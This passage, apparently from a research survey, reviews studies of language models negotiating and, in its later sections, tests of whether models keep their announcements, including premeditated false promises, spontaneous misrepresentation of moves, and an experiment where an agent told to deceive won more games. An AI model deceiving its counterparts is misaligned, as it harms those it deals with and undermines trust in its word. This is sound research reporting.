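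Since Cicero, researchers have let language models call a solver, had copies of a model rehearse against each other, trained models on the results of their negotiations, and put strategic advice in the prompt.

### Measuring success in a negotiation

Suppose a seller will accept no less than $60 for a bicycle and a buyer will pay no more than $100. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal, so they have $40 of gain to divide. If they agree on $90, the seller gets $30 of it, or 75%. With a seller's limit of $s$, a buyer's limit of $b$ and a price of $p$,

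$$\text{seller's share} = \frac{p - s}{b - s}, \qquad \text{buyer's share} = \frac{b - p}{b - s}.$$

The deal rate is the percentage of negotiations that end in agreement. A high rate is good only if a worthwhile deal exists. If the buyer will pay at most $50 for the bicycle and the seller needs more than that, any deal is a mistake by at least one side. The average share of the gain per deal can also mislead, because it leaves out negotiations that fail. A seller who gets 75% of the gain but closes only half of the possible deals averages 37.5% across all of them, less than a seller who always settles for 50%.

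When the parties negotiate only over price, any deal between their limits achieves the whole joint gain, and the price determines how they divide it. When they negotiate over several issues, they can reach a deal and still miss some of the gain. If a car buyer cares most about fast delivery and the seller about a large down payment, both do worse with slow delivery and a small down payment than with fast delivery and a large one. A deal is Pareto-efficient if no other deal would make one side better off without making the other worse off.

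### Two-party bargaining without a planner

The largest of these studies, *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), led from Yale University, shows how well models bargain with only a prompt. It covered 15,000 negotiations among five models. Each model played both buyer and seller against every other model and against itself, over the same 600 products. For 400 of those products, there was a price that would benefit both sides.

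The models could send each other free-form messages, but they made and accepted offers through separate commands, so the researchers never had to guess whether a price in a message was a real offer. The models' prompt included advice to open ambitiously, concede gradually and check every price against their limit. The table covers the products for which a good deal was possible.

| Model | Deal rate as buyer | Share of gain as buyer | Deal rate as seller | Share of gain as seller |
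|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98% | 47% | 96% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 45% | 92% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94% | 34% | 95% | 58% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94% | 35% | 92% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 24% | 95% | 58% |

The models closed about 94% of the possible deals overall, so a planner has little room to raise the deal rate in single-price haggling. They differed much more in the share of the gain they kept. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its minimum price, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded faster than any other seller, so it lost few deals because of its high opening price. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and got the smallest share and the fewest deals.

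OpenAI's o3 is a reasoning model, so its lead fits the idea that long reasoning can replace a planner. But the five models differ in many other ways, and Bergemann and colleagues did not compare o3 with a version that reasons less.

The models also sometimes made the plain error of agreeing to sell at a loss. When no price suited both sides, sellers facing o3 did so in 5% of negotiations, GPT-4.1 in 11.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%. A simple program that blocks any price below the seller's minimum would have prevented all of these sales.

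### A solver that proposes offers

*ASTRA* (Kwon, Hae and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model a linear programming solver, a standard tool that maximises a formula subject to limits. The language model runs the negotiation and calls the solver when it has to make an offer, whereas in Cicero the planner chose the moves and the language model described them.

The agents divided camping supplies, which each side valued differently. The ASTRA agent begins by asking what its partner wants most, and revises its estimate of the partner's priorities during the talks. It then builds each offer in three steps.

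The agent first compares the partner's last two offers. It treats the change as generous if the partner now asks for less, and as greedy if the partner asks for more. It also checks whether the latest offer divides the points fairly.

Next, the language model chooses a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and a ceiling $S_{\max}$ on its own score, and the solver finds the division that maximises

$$S_a + (1 - \lambda)S_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad S_a \le S_{\max}.$$

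$S_a$ is the agent's score and $S_p$ is its estimate of the partner's. This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the one in piKL, Cicero's planning method. The agent set $\lambda$ to around 0.9 for greedy partners and 0.3 for generous ones, so it is more generous to partners who are generous. Even at $\lambda = 0$, it never gives the partner's points more weight than its own.

In a made-up example, there are three units each of food, water and firewood. A unit of each is worth 5, 4 and 3 points to the agent, and 3, 4 and 5 points to its partner. With a ceiling of 27 points, the agent could take all the food and water, leaving the partner the firewood, worth 15 points. It could also reach 27 by taking two units of food, two of water and all the firewood, but the partner would then get only 7 points. The solver picks the first division because the agent scores the same either way and the first is easier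 for the partner to accept. If the agent lowers its ceiling to 23, it gives up one unit of water and the partner's score rises to 19.

The solver runs many times with slightly different weights and ceilings, partly because the agent may be wrong about the partner's values. Finally, the language model picks from the best results. It plays the partner to estimate how acceptable each offer is, and ranks the offers by how well they fit a negotiating tactic. Acceptability counts for 35% of the final score and tactics for 65%.

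Kwon and colleagues ran 100 negotiations per condition against a partner based on GPT-4o. The scores below include failed negotiations, which apparently earned each side 5 points, judging by the averages.

| Agent | Deal rate | Agent's score | Partner's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with ASTRA | 84% | 21.2 | 13.0 | 34.2 |
| GPT-4o without ASTRA | 96% | 20.1 | 16.4 | 36.5 |
| Small model trained by reinforcement learning | 100% | 18.9 | 19.1 | 37.9 |

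ASTRA raised its own side's score by 1.1 points and lowered the partner's by 3.4. The two sides' joint gain over the 10 points they would get without a deal fell by about 9%. Kwon and colleagues emphasise a larger benefit, 24.3 points against 20.8, but that comparison excludes failed negotiations.

The failures seem to come from the agent demanding more and walking away when its partner won't move, not from the solver itself. When ASTRA did reach a deal, the total was slightly higher than without it (38.8 points against 37.6), so the solver may well find more efficient divisions. In a separate test, the agent chose among the solver's offers only by how acceptable they seemed. It then reached a deal 97% of the time, and the total rose to 37.1 points, a little more than without ASTRA. So the solver can serve both sides or mainly one, depending on how the agent chooses among its offers.

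### Rehearsing against copies of the model

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play*, replaced the solver with more language-model calls. Before a game starts, the model writes a strategy in plain English for each side. Then, in every round of rehearsal, it writes a new strategy for each side that should do well against a summary of everything the opponent has tried so far:

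$$\pi_i^{t+1} = \text{BestResponse}\left(\text{Summary}(\pi_j^0, \dots, \pi_j^t)\right)$$

Here $\pi_i^t$ is player $i$'s written strategy in round $t$, and player $j$ is the opponent. After the last round, the model summarises all of a player's strategies into a single strategy to use.

The method comes from fictitious play, an old game theory technique in which each player responds to the average of the opponent's past play. Players who respond only to the opponent's latest strategy can cycle forever. In rock-paper-scissors, one would switch to paper to beat rock, the other would switch to scissors, and so on. Responding to the average leads both players towards an even mix of the three. Cicero's planner also averaged over rounds, but it averaged probabilities. This method summarizes written strategies, and the summary may not be a true average of them.

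Shen and colleagues tested this with Qwen3.5-35B in 13 games. In a tournament where 0.5 means breaking even, the rehearsed strategies averaged 0.533, and strategies that the same model wrote in one go averaged 0.500. Only four of the games involve bargaining, and in those the rehearsed strategies averaged 0.508 and the others 0.509. Rehearsal helped slightly in the bargaining games when an opponent had ten rounds to look for weaknesses. The worst-case score was then 0.496 with rehearsal and 0.469 without it.

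The scoring makes even these figures hard to interpret. A player wins by getting more than the other side. If two players are dividing $100 and one accepts $40, that player loses. If it refuses, both get nothing and the game is a draw. A strategy can therefore do well by rejecting every deal that gives the opponent more, and the experiment does not show whether rehearsal produces more agreements.

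### Training on results

A model can also learn to bargain better through training, so that it needs no planner during the negotiation. Bergemann and colleagues tried this with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The models first learned to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had conducted with itself. They were then trained by reinforcement learning on the results of their own negotiations against GPT-4.1.

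The two training stages had opposite effects. As a seller against GPT-4.1, the untrained 14B model closed 97% of possible deals and kept 39% of the gain. Imitation made it bargain much harder, and its deal rate fell to 49%. Reinforcement learning raised the deal rate to 99%, but the model's share of the gain was then 40%, almost the same as before training.

After reinforcement learning, the 8B model sold at a loss in 6.5% of its negotiations with o3-mini where no good deal existed, up from 4% before any training. Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which was zero both for walking away and for accepting a loss, so the model had no incentive to prefer walking away.

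When a good deal did exist, though, becoming more accommodating raised the model's average gain. After imitation, sellers closed 49% of deals and kept at most 68% of the gain in any price range, for an average of at most about 33% when failures count as zero. After reinforcement learning, they closed 99% of deals with a 40% share, for an average of about 40%. Reinforcement learning therefore improved what the reward measured, but the two training stages together left the model only slightly better off than the 38% it averaged without training.

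Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, also trained small models on game results, but tried to stop them from learning harmful strategies. Their objective subtracts three penalties from the agent's expected payoff $u$:

$$J = u - \lambda_e e - \lambda_c c - \lambda_x x$$

Here $e$ measures how much aggressive opponents gain at the agent's expense, $c$ measures harmful collusion, and $x$ measures harm outside the agent's own payoff, which in negotiation is the rate of breakdowns. Each $\lambda$ sets the size of a penalty. In the negotiations, both sides submit demands at the same time, without any conversation, and get nothing if the demands are incompatible.

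A 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 learned a game about dividing books, hats and balls. Its payoff rose from 6.0 to 10.9, but the share of negotiations that broke down fell only from 70% to 60%. Qwen 3.5-4B learned a simpler game about dividing ten points. Its payoff doubled from 1.1 to 2.2, and its breakdown rate fell by the same small amount. Both models therefore improved their payoffs more than their rate of agreement.

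These results also come from the more favourable pairings of model and game. When Arumugam and colleagues swapped the games, aggressive opponents exploited both models more after training than before. The experiments include no version trained on payoff alone, so they cannot show that the penalties caused any of the gains. In the published algorithm, the penalties may not even have affected learning. It subtracts the same total penalty $P$ from the payoff $u_r$ of every attempt and then compares each attempt with the average $\bar{u} - P$:

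$$(u_r - P) - (\bar{u} - P) = u_r - \bar{u}$$

The penalty cancels out. Arumugam and colleagues write elsewhere that they measured exploitation separately for each attempt, which would avoid this problem, but their printed algorithm does not measure it that way.

### Knowing what the other side wants

A planner should help most when a model understands the situation but chooses badly. Two studies from May 2026 suggest that this happens often.

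In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated the sale of a car. The buyer and seller had to settle ten terms, including the price, delivery date and warranty. In some negotiations, the researchers gave one or both sides a ranked list of the other side's priorities.

The models used this list when they reasoned about their partner, but they did not use it to get a better deal. When only the seller knew the other side's priorities, the buyer's average result rose from 0.65 to 0.72 and the seller's fell from 0.45 to 0.40, on a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is ideal. The share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 22%. Sellers tended to give buyers what they wanted without asking for anything in return. For instance, a seller who gave up its preferred car model did not get a noticeably higher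 price. The final price depended much more on the first price either side mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

Cosentino and colleagues then tried to fix this with a template that made the model write down, before each offer, what it would concede and what it would demand in exchange. They ran 100 negotiations per condition. When both sides knew each other's priorities, the deal rate fell from 87% to 80%, a difference that could be due to chance. If failed negotiations count as zero, the two sides' combined result fell from about 1.01 to 0.93. The deals were also no closer to Pareto-efficient.

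This is evidence against one way of prompting for a plan, but only weak evidence against planners. The template makes the model state a trade but doesn't search for the best trade or calculate how the other side will respond over several turns. ASTRA's solver does at least search for the best trade.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) looked for the same kind of gap inside the models, using card games, a word game and simple repeated games rather than negotiations. For each hidden fact, such as an opponent's card, the researchers trained a simple statistical model, called a probe, to predict the fact from the language model's internal activity. In four of five tests, the probe was more accurate than the answer the language model gave when asked directly.

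They also calculated that choosing the best action for the beliefs decoded by the probes would have raised payoffs in about 95% of games, but adding those beliefs to the prompt did not consistently help. The models apparently needed better information less than they needed a better way to calculate the best action from their beliefs, which a planner provides.

The 95% figure probably overstates how much a planner would help a current reasoning model. In the repeated games, the researchers told the model to reply with only the letter of its action, so it could not write out its reasoning. They also trained the probes on the correct answers, so a probe may pick up information that the model cannot use. Finally, the figure measures how often payoffs would improve, not by how much.

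### More than two parties

When several parties negotiate, a change that wins over one can lose another. Scoreable games test whether language models can find a deal that enough parties will accept. Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced a set of these games for language models in 2024. According to *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2025), Abdelnabi's team adapted the main game from HarborCo, a classroom exercise about building a sports complex.

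The table shows a smaller, made-up version. Each cell gives a party's points for the two options, in the order listed. Each party knows only its own scores. A deal passes if at least three of the four parties, including the developer and the ministry, which each have a veto, reach their minimum.

| Issue | Developer | Ministry | Union | Environmental group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site: harbour / inland | 40 / 10 | 20 / 30 | 20 / 10 | 0 / 80 |
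| Local hiring: required / optional | 0 / 20 | 30 / 10 | 70 / 0 | 10 / 0 |
| Public funding: high / low | 40 / 10 | 0 / 40 | 10 / 0 | 0 / 10 |
| Minimum score | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Three of the eight possible deals pass. An inland site with required local hiring and high funding gives the four parties 50, 60, 90 and 90 points, so everyone reaches their minimum. Moving the project to the harbour changes the scores to 80, 50, 100 and 10. That deal still passes, and the developer prefers it, but the environmental group gets only 10 points. A harbour site with optional hiring and low funding gives both veto holders 70 points but fails because the union and the environmental group fall short of their minimums.

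The full game has six parties, five issues and 720 possible deals. Only 55 deals satisfy at least five parties including both veto holders, and 12 satisfy all six. The parties take turns making proposals for 24 rounds, and then the leading party makes a final proposal, which decides the result. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) uses a version in which the first proposal to pass ends the negotiation. This changes the incentives, because the others may settle without a party that holds out for more.

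Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, repeated the original experiments with 14 models, most of which the original study had not tested. They ran 20 games per model, with the same model in all six roles. The table shows some of their results for the main game and the original result for GPT-4.

| Negotiators | Final deal passes | Final deal satisfies all six |
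|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75% | 10% |
| GPT-4 (original study) | 81% | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60% | 0% |
| Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 90% | 65% |
| Simple program without language | 63% | 47% |

The comparison between the two Llama models is the best evidence here that reasoning helps. DeepSeek made the second model by training the first, Llama 3.3 70B, on examples of long reasoning, so the two are otherwise very similar. The rise from 0 to 13 unanimous deals in 20 games is too large to be chance. This suggests that a model can learn much of the necessary planning without a separate planner.

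Asking a model to plan had much less effect. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues tested eight pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they included a planning step. On average, GPT-4o mini reached a passing deal in 47% of games with the step and 48% without it. Qwen2.5-72B reached one in 89% of games with the step and 85% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The simple program is a useful comparison because it involves no conversation and has no model of the other parties. Each party in turn changes the latest proposal in its own favor, one issue at a time, and stops once the proposal meets its minimum, which leaves room for the others. This program found more unanimous deals than GPT-4 in all four of the games where Carrasco Pollo and colleagues tried it, though in one game the margin was only 82% to 81%. The reasoning-trained Llama did better than the program in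 the main game, the only one Llama played.

These scores do not rank models reliably. Mistral Small reached a passing deal in 80% of the main games but in none of the games in another scenario, where Qwen2.5-72B reached one in 80%. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues also found that the original scoring code lowered the leading party's minimum by ten points, which may have inflated GPT-4's results.

None of these experiments gave a language model a separate planner. Cicero's simulations compared agents with and without one in seven-player Diplomacy, and the planner helped a great deal, but the simulations measured game scores rather than agreements. The effect on agreements could easily be negative if every party's planner pursued only that party's score. When Carrasco Pollo and colleagues told all six parties to be greedy, Qwen2.5-72B's success rate fell from 85% to 15%, although GPT-4o mini's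 barely changed. Similarly, 85% of ASTRA's two-party negotiations ended without a deal when its partner was also greedy. A direct test would use the same reasoning model throughout, give a solver to one of the six parties and then to all six, and compare how many parties reach their minimum each time.

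## Do today's language models keep their word?

In recent tests, language models have broken anywhere from none to nearly all of their announcements, and the same model's rate can differ by more than 80 percentage points between games. The evidence comes from simple games with known payoffs, a conquest game with private deals, and Diplomacy. Most of the models tested date from 2025 or early 2026, and newer ones may behave differently.

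### Announce, act, compare

The simplest way to test an agent's honesty is to have it announce a move, let it move, and compare the two. Whether the agent gains by breaking its word depends on the game. Suppose two diners agree to split the bill evenly. An expensive dish is worth $10 to the person who eats it and costs $8, while a cheap one is worth $5 and costs $2. Each diner's payoff is the value of their own dish minus half the bill. The first number in each cell is the first diner's payoff.

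| | Second diner orders cheap | Second diner orders expensive |
|---|---|---|
| First diner orders cheap | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First diner orders expensive | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both announce "cheap", the first diner gets 3 by keeping to the announcement and 5 by breaking it. In general, if everyone else does what they announced, player $i$'s temptation to break an announcement is

$$\Gamma_i = \max_{a_i} u_i(a_i, a_{-i}^{\text{pub}}) - u_i(a_i^{\text{pub}}, a_{-i}^{\text{pub}}),$$

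where $a^{\text{pub}}$ stands for the announced moves and $u_i$ for the player's payoff. Here the temptation is $5 - 3 = 2$. The false announcement itself helps the first diner only if it makes the second more likely to order cheap. If the second diner was going to order the expensive dish anyway, the first gets 2 with or without the lie.

In other games, breaking an announcement can be harmless. Suppose two workers each choose an effort from 0 to 5 and earn three times the lower of the two efforts minus twice their own. If one announces 5 and the other 2, the first gets $6 - 10 = -4$ by keeping to 5 and $6 - 4 = 2$ by dropping to 2. The second worker's payoff is the same either way.

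A broken promise, such as Italy's about Munich, does not by itself prove intent to deceive, and an agent that keeps its word may have planned to break it and then changed its mind.

*Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) tested 18 models on two-player payoff tables like the one above. A model could write freely to the other player before the moves, and nobody told it to deceive. Taylor and Bergen varied the payoffs, the order of play and whether the prompt said that lying is morally wrong. Every model misrepresented its move in some conditions, and models generally did so more often when it would benefit them. Models with stronger reasoning also misrepresented their moves more often.

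That last result is a correlation among mostly older models, which differ in many ways besides reasoning. A weak model may look honest because it doesn't notice that a lie would help it. The trend also doesn't hold in Casey and colleagues' game, which mainly tests withholding. Of the eight models they tested, the middle of three GPT-5.6 models had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour, not a weaker model. Li and Shirado, in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, found that reasoning models cooperate less in economic games, but this isn't necessarily dishonest, since a model can openly refuse to cooperate.

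### Announcements that the models did not choose

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six games, each played once. The games include the diner's game and the effort game, both with three to five players. In the volunteer's dilemma, at least one player must give up a small gain, or everyone takes a large loss. In the bar game, going out is fun only if fewer than half the players go. The other two are about overfishing a lake and paying into a shared pool.

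For every possible combination of announcements, the researchers told each model what it and the others had "publicly announced", then asked for its real move. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

These figures look alarming, but the models never chose the announcements. A model that ignored its assigned announcement completely, and simply made whatever move it thought best, would break it half the time in the three games with two moves and five times out of six in the three games with six moves. Its average would be

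$$\frac{3 \times \frac{1}{2} + 3 \times \frac{5}{6}}{6} = \frac{2}{3} \approx 66.7\%.$$

GPT-5-mini scored exactly what a model would score by ignoring the announcement, in every game and at every group size. The overall average was lower, at 56.6%, so the models kept to the announcement somewhat more than if they had ignored it.

Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same choices. They argue that a model willing to break an assigned commitment would probably break its own too. That seems doubtful, because a model that chooses its own announcements can limit them to what it is prepared to do.

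Their breakdown by who gains is more informative than the average. For each kind of departure, they counted how often a model took the opportunity when it had one, assuming the other players did as they had announced.

| Kind of departure | Effect on the model | Effect on the group | Opportunities taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Gains | No worse | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Gains | Worse | 38.4% |
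| Altruistic | Does not gain | Better | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Does not gain | No better | 19.3% |

On average, the models were thus less willing to gain at the group's expense, but they differed widely. GPT-5 took almost every selfish opportunity in the diner's and shared-pool games, while Qwen3-30B took none in the shared-pool game.

Calling these departures "win-win" is also generous. If two players announce that they will volunteer, either can back out and gain $1 while the other still prevents the loss. But if both back out and nobody else volunteers, everyone loses $5. Each departure still counts as win-win because it is classified as if the other volunteer had kept their word.

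Shi and colleagues also had a judge model, GPT-5.1, read the explanations for 20,428 departures from promises. For most models, the majority of explanations showed little or no recognition that the model was breaking a promise. The researchers conclude that the main problem is that models pursue payoff without reflection, rather than deliberately deceive. The explanations are weak evidence for this, since the prompt asked only for "brief reasoning" and the models had not made the promises themselves.

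### Private plans in repeated games

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let models make their own announcements to find out whether they plan to break their word. Five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, each agent first wrote a private plan stating its intended move and announcement. The agents then made their public announcements one after another, saw them all, and moved. Afterwards they saw everyone's moves and rated how much they trusted each other.

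A break counts as premeditated if the announcement already differed from the private plan:

$$\text{premeditation rate} = \frac{\#(a^{\text{act}} \neq a^{\text{pub}} \text{ and } a^{\text{pub}} \neq a^{\text{plan}})}{\#(a^{\text{act}} \neq a^{\text{pub}})}$$

The rates of broken announcements varied enormously between games, even when all five agents ran on the same model.

| Model | A low rate | A high rate |
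|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (effort game) | 61.9% (volunteer's dilemma) |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (effort game) | 96.7% (diner's game) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (fishing) | 98.6% (bar game) |

In the games with the highest rates, more than 90% of the breaks were premeditated. Premeditation is much better evidence of lying than a mismatch alone, because the agent wrote down one intention and announced another. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a written plan may not reflect what drives the model's choice. The agent also saw its plan again before it moved, which may have made it more likely to follow through.

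The volunteer's dilemma shows the opposite pattern. GPT-5.2 broke 10% of its announcements there in the first round and 33% to 38% by the fifth, but only 4.5% of its breaks were premeditated. An agent that offers to volunteer may then hear another agent offer too, which makes it profitable to back out. Most of these breaks look like changes of mind rather than lies.

Agents can break most of their announcements without being selfish. In the diner's game, GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one, and earned 2.00 each. Llama agents broke 98.4% of their announcements, but they did so by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one. They earned 2.99 each, just under the 3.00 they would have earned if all five had always ordered the cheap dish. A test that only checks whether orders match announcements gives the two groups nearly the same score.

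Playing repeated rounds made some agents more honest but not more cooperative. When one Claude agent joined four GPT agents in the diner's game, about 90% of the first-round announcements were false promises to order the cheap dish. By the fourth round, all the agents were truthfully announcing that they would order the expensive one. Their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, while their payoffs stayed at 2.00.

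A single Llama agent did badly in mixed groups. It earned 0.82 per round among four GPT agents, who earned 2.37 each, and 0.02 among four Claude agents, who earned 2.62 each. Shi and colleagues think Llama treated the others' announcements as binding while GPT and Claude did not.

There is a simpler explanation. A lone diner who orders cheap while four others order expensive gets −1.8, compared with 2 for ordering expensive too. The payoffs in the Claude group fit a Llama agent that ordered cheap in about 52% of rounds while the others always ordered expensive:

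$$0.52 \times (-1.8) + 0.48 \times 2 \approx 0.02$$

Llama agents also ordered the cheap dish when they played only each other, even though they had all announced the expensive one. The lone agent may therefore have lost money because it tended to order the cheap dish, whether or not it believed the others.

### Are language models more reliable than people?

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people in a longer game based on *Risk*, in which players conquer territory with troops and dice. The game, called C2C, has four players on a map of 12 territories. Each player's secret objective is to control two regions at diagonally opposite corners, and the first to achieve their objective wins. Players see only the territories they own or border.

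On each turn, a player can open one private conversation of up to eight messages. Players may promise not to attack, plan joint attacks, share information or send each other troops. Each player can place up to two troops per turn on someone else's territory, so they have something concrete to trade. The rules let players lie and do not enforce deals. In one game, Yellow hid from Blue that their objectives conflicted, allied with Blue, forgave a betrayal to keep receiving troops, and finally betrayed Blue to win.

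Forty students and faculty members at the University of California, Berkeley won 41.5% of the 82 games they played, each against three language-model agents. The agents ran on six models from the Gemini, Grok and GPT families. O'Neill and colleagues then replayed the same starting positions with agents in all four seats. In the human's seat, agents drawn from the six models won 22.0% of games, and agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest models, won 44.6%.

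The researchers measure reliability with a follow-through rate:

$$\text{follow-through rate} = \frac{\text{agreed actions the player carried out}}{\text{agreed actions the player was obliged to carry out}}$$

GPT-5.2 extracted the agreements from each conversation, and a program checked them against later moves. A promise of troops counted only if it was explicit, so "I have your back" did not qualify.

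People followed through on 65.4% of their agreements, the mixed agents on 70.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 77.7%. The study's abstract describes people as "significantly less reliable partners", but the difference is significant only in comparison with Gemini. The gap between people and the mixed agents could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.43$).

People also made different promises. They promised troops in about one of every 16 deals, while the mixed agents did in more than one of every three. If sending troops once is easier than leaving a border alone for several turns, this difference could by itself lower the rate at which people kept their promises. People may also feel less obliged to keep their word to a program, just as players told more lies to Cicero than to each other.

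GPT-5.2 also judged whether agents had deceived their partners, based partly on the private reasons the agents gave for their messages. It found deception in 31.2% of Gemini's negotiations, despite Gemini's high follow-through rate, and in 20.2% of the mixed agents'. There is no comparable figure for people because they did not record their reasons.

### Does deception win games?

O'Neill and colleagues next changed the instructions of one agent per game and ran 162 games for each version.

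| Added instruction | Games won | Negotiations with deception | Agreements kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 21.1% | 70.6% |
| Use deception when necessary | 32.7% | 83.0% | 62.2% |
| Propose ambitious deals in your own favour | 30.9% | 30.3% | 63.9% |
| Ask others for troops | 30.9% | 22.9% | 69.6% |
| Keep negotiating with a single partner | 16.7% | 7.4% | 77.0% |

Telling the agent to deceive raised its win rate from 22.2% to 32.7%. But the agent that asked for troops won 50 games, compared with 53 for the agent told to deceive, and it deceived hardly more than usual. This experiment therefore provides little evidence that deception works better than bargaining for more help. An agent barred from negotiating won 12.3% of its games, so negotiating clearly mattered.

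The gains are uncertain. Each of the three improvements is statistically significant by the usual test, but none would remain significant after a strict correction for the five changes the researchers tried. The deceptive agent also faced no consequences after the game ended.

How often a model keeps its agreements is a poor measure of how often it deceives. Instructing models to deceive roughly quadrupled the share of negotiations with deception but lowered the share of agreements kept by only about eight percentage points.

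### General models in Diplomacy

Cicero needed special training to play Diplomacy. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built software that lets ordinary language models play the full game, including private negotiation. The software describes the board in text, lists legal orders, and keeps a private diary for each player. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) uses a judge model to label the tactics in each message. It examines how those tactics relate to success, not whether players keep their promises.

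Duffy and colleagues tracked the promises that four models made in eight games each. Each model always played France, mostly against small and fairly weak models. A GPT-4o judge looked for promises in France's messages and sorted them into four types. If it found several candidates, the researchers kept the one it was most confident about. A second GPT-4o judge compared the promises with France's next orders. The table shows the share of each type that France broke.

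| Model | Defence | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Overall, Gemini broke the smallest share of its promises, an average of 35.2% per game, and Kimi broke the largest, 51.2%. Part of this gap comes from what the models promised. Nearly half of Kimi's promises were about joint attacks, a type of promise that all the models often broke. If Gemini had made the same mix of promises as Kimi and broken each type at its own rate, it would have broken about 40% overall.

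Duffy and colleagues suggest that models break the promises that would most limit their freedom. But promises of support are also the easiest to break by accident. The software did not list possible supports for other countries' units, so the model had to work out the exact order itself. According to the instructions, each model would also see only its own summary of the negotiations when it wrote its orders, so it could forget a promise that the summary left out.

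The judges are another source of error. When the researchers ran GPT-4o three times on 50 messages with different amounts of randomness, the runs agreed 84% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance. Agreement between runs also doesn't measure how often GPT-4o is right.

The software does collect better evidence of intent. After each round of talks, the model writes down the moves it has agreed to and "whether you intend to fulfil them". An evaluator could use these notes to separate promises the model already meant to break from those it later dropped or forgot. The betrayal rates do not take the notes into account, because the second judge saw only promises and orders.

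The researchers' examples do include private notes. In one game, Kimi played France and threatened Italy with war unless it pulled back its armies. Italy complied, but Kimi invaded about a year and a half of game time later, noting in its diary that its army in Tuscany was "positioned to threaten Italy". The note shows that the invasion was deliberate, but not what Kimi intended when it made the demand.

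Negotiation may also hold some models back. OpenAI's o3 outscored Kimi by 3.1 points in games without messages, but by only 0.65 points in games with them. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations with its allies made it reluctant to attack them. They did not track o3's promises, so this remains a guess.

### Why the rates differ so much

Payoffs explain much of the variation in the simple games, where an evaluator can calculate exactly what an agent would gain by breaking its announcement. The C2C and Diplomacy studies don't report this gain for each promise, so their rates may include many promises that the agents had no reason to break.

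Repeated play can raise or lower the rate at which agents break their announcements. Claude agents in the diner's game broke every announcement in the first round, 6% in the second and between 12% and 28% after that. Llama agents broke at least 95% in each of the ten rounds of the bar game, so the prospect of further rounds apparently gave them no incentive to protect their reputation.

Instructions matter too, and none of these experiments used neutral ones. In both of their studies, Shi and colleagues told the models to maximise their own outcome. In the repeated games, they asked each agent separately what it planned to do and what it would say, then asked for its "ACTUAL" move, which may suggest that the answers should differ. The C2C agents started conversations with a tool named "collude" and read that deals "are flexible and may change over time". In Diplomacy, the stated goal was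 "world domination". These rates therefore describe models told to win, and a model told to protect a long-term business relationship might behave quite differently.

Finally, the studies count different things as promises. The Diplomacy judge accepted suggestions that begin with "Let's" or "We should", while C2C counted a promise of troops only if it gave an explicit number. A loose definition also counts vague proposals that the speaker may never have considered binding.

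The choice of denominator can matter even more. Wongkamjan and colleagues' detector found broken commitments in under 1% of Cicero's messages to people, while Duffy and colleagues report that general models broke 35% to 51% of their promises. These rates can't be compared directly because the first is a share of all messages and the second a share of promises. An agent that sends 100 messages, makes ten promises and breaks four of them has a rate of 4% on the first measure and 40% on the second.

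## Can lies in a negotiation be detected?

Detectors can find some lies, but they miss most of the ones people tell in Diplomacy. The most precise method so far rarely flags an honest player as lying, but it catches only about a quarter of the lies. When the speaker is a language model, researchers can also examine the model's internal activity, which in some tests separates lies from truths almost perfectly. The results are usually worse for lies that differ from those in the detector's training data.

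### Twelve games with labelled lies

To test a lie detector, researchers need messages that they know to be lies. Peskov, Cheng and colleagues collected some from twelve games of Diplomacy between people for *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020). Senders labelled each private message as true or a lie, and recipients labelled whether it seemed true. The senders' labels record what they believed, which researchers cannot tell from the players' orders alone.

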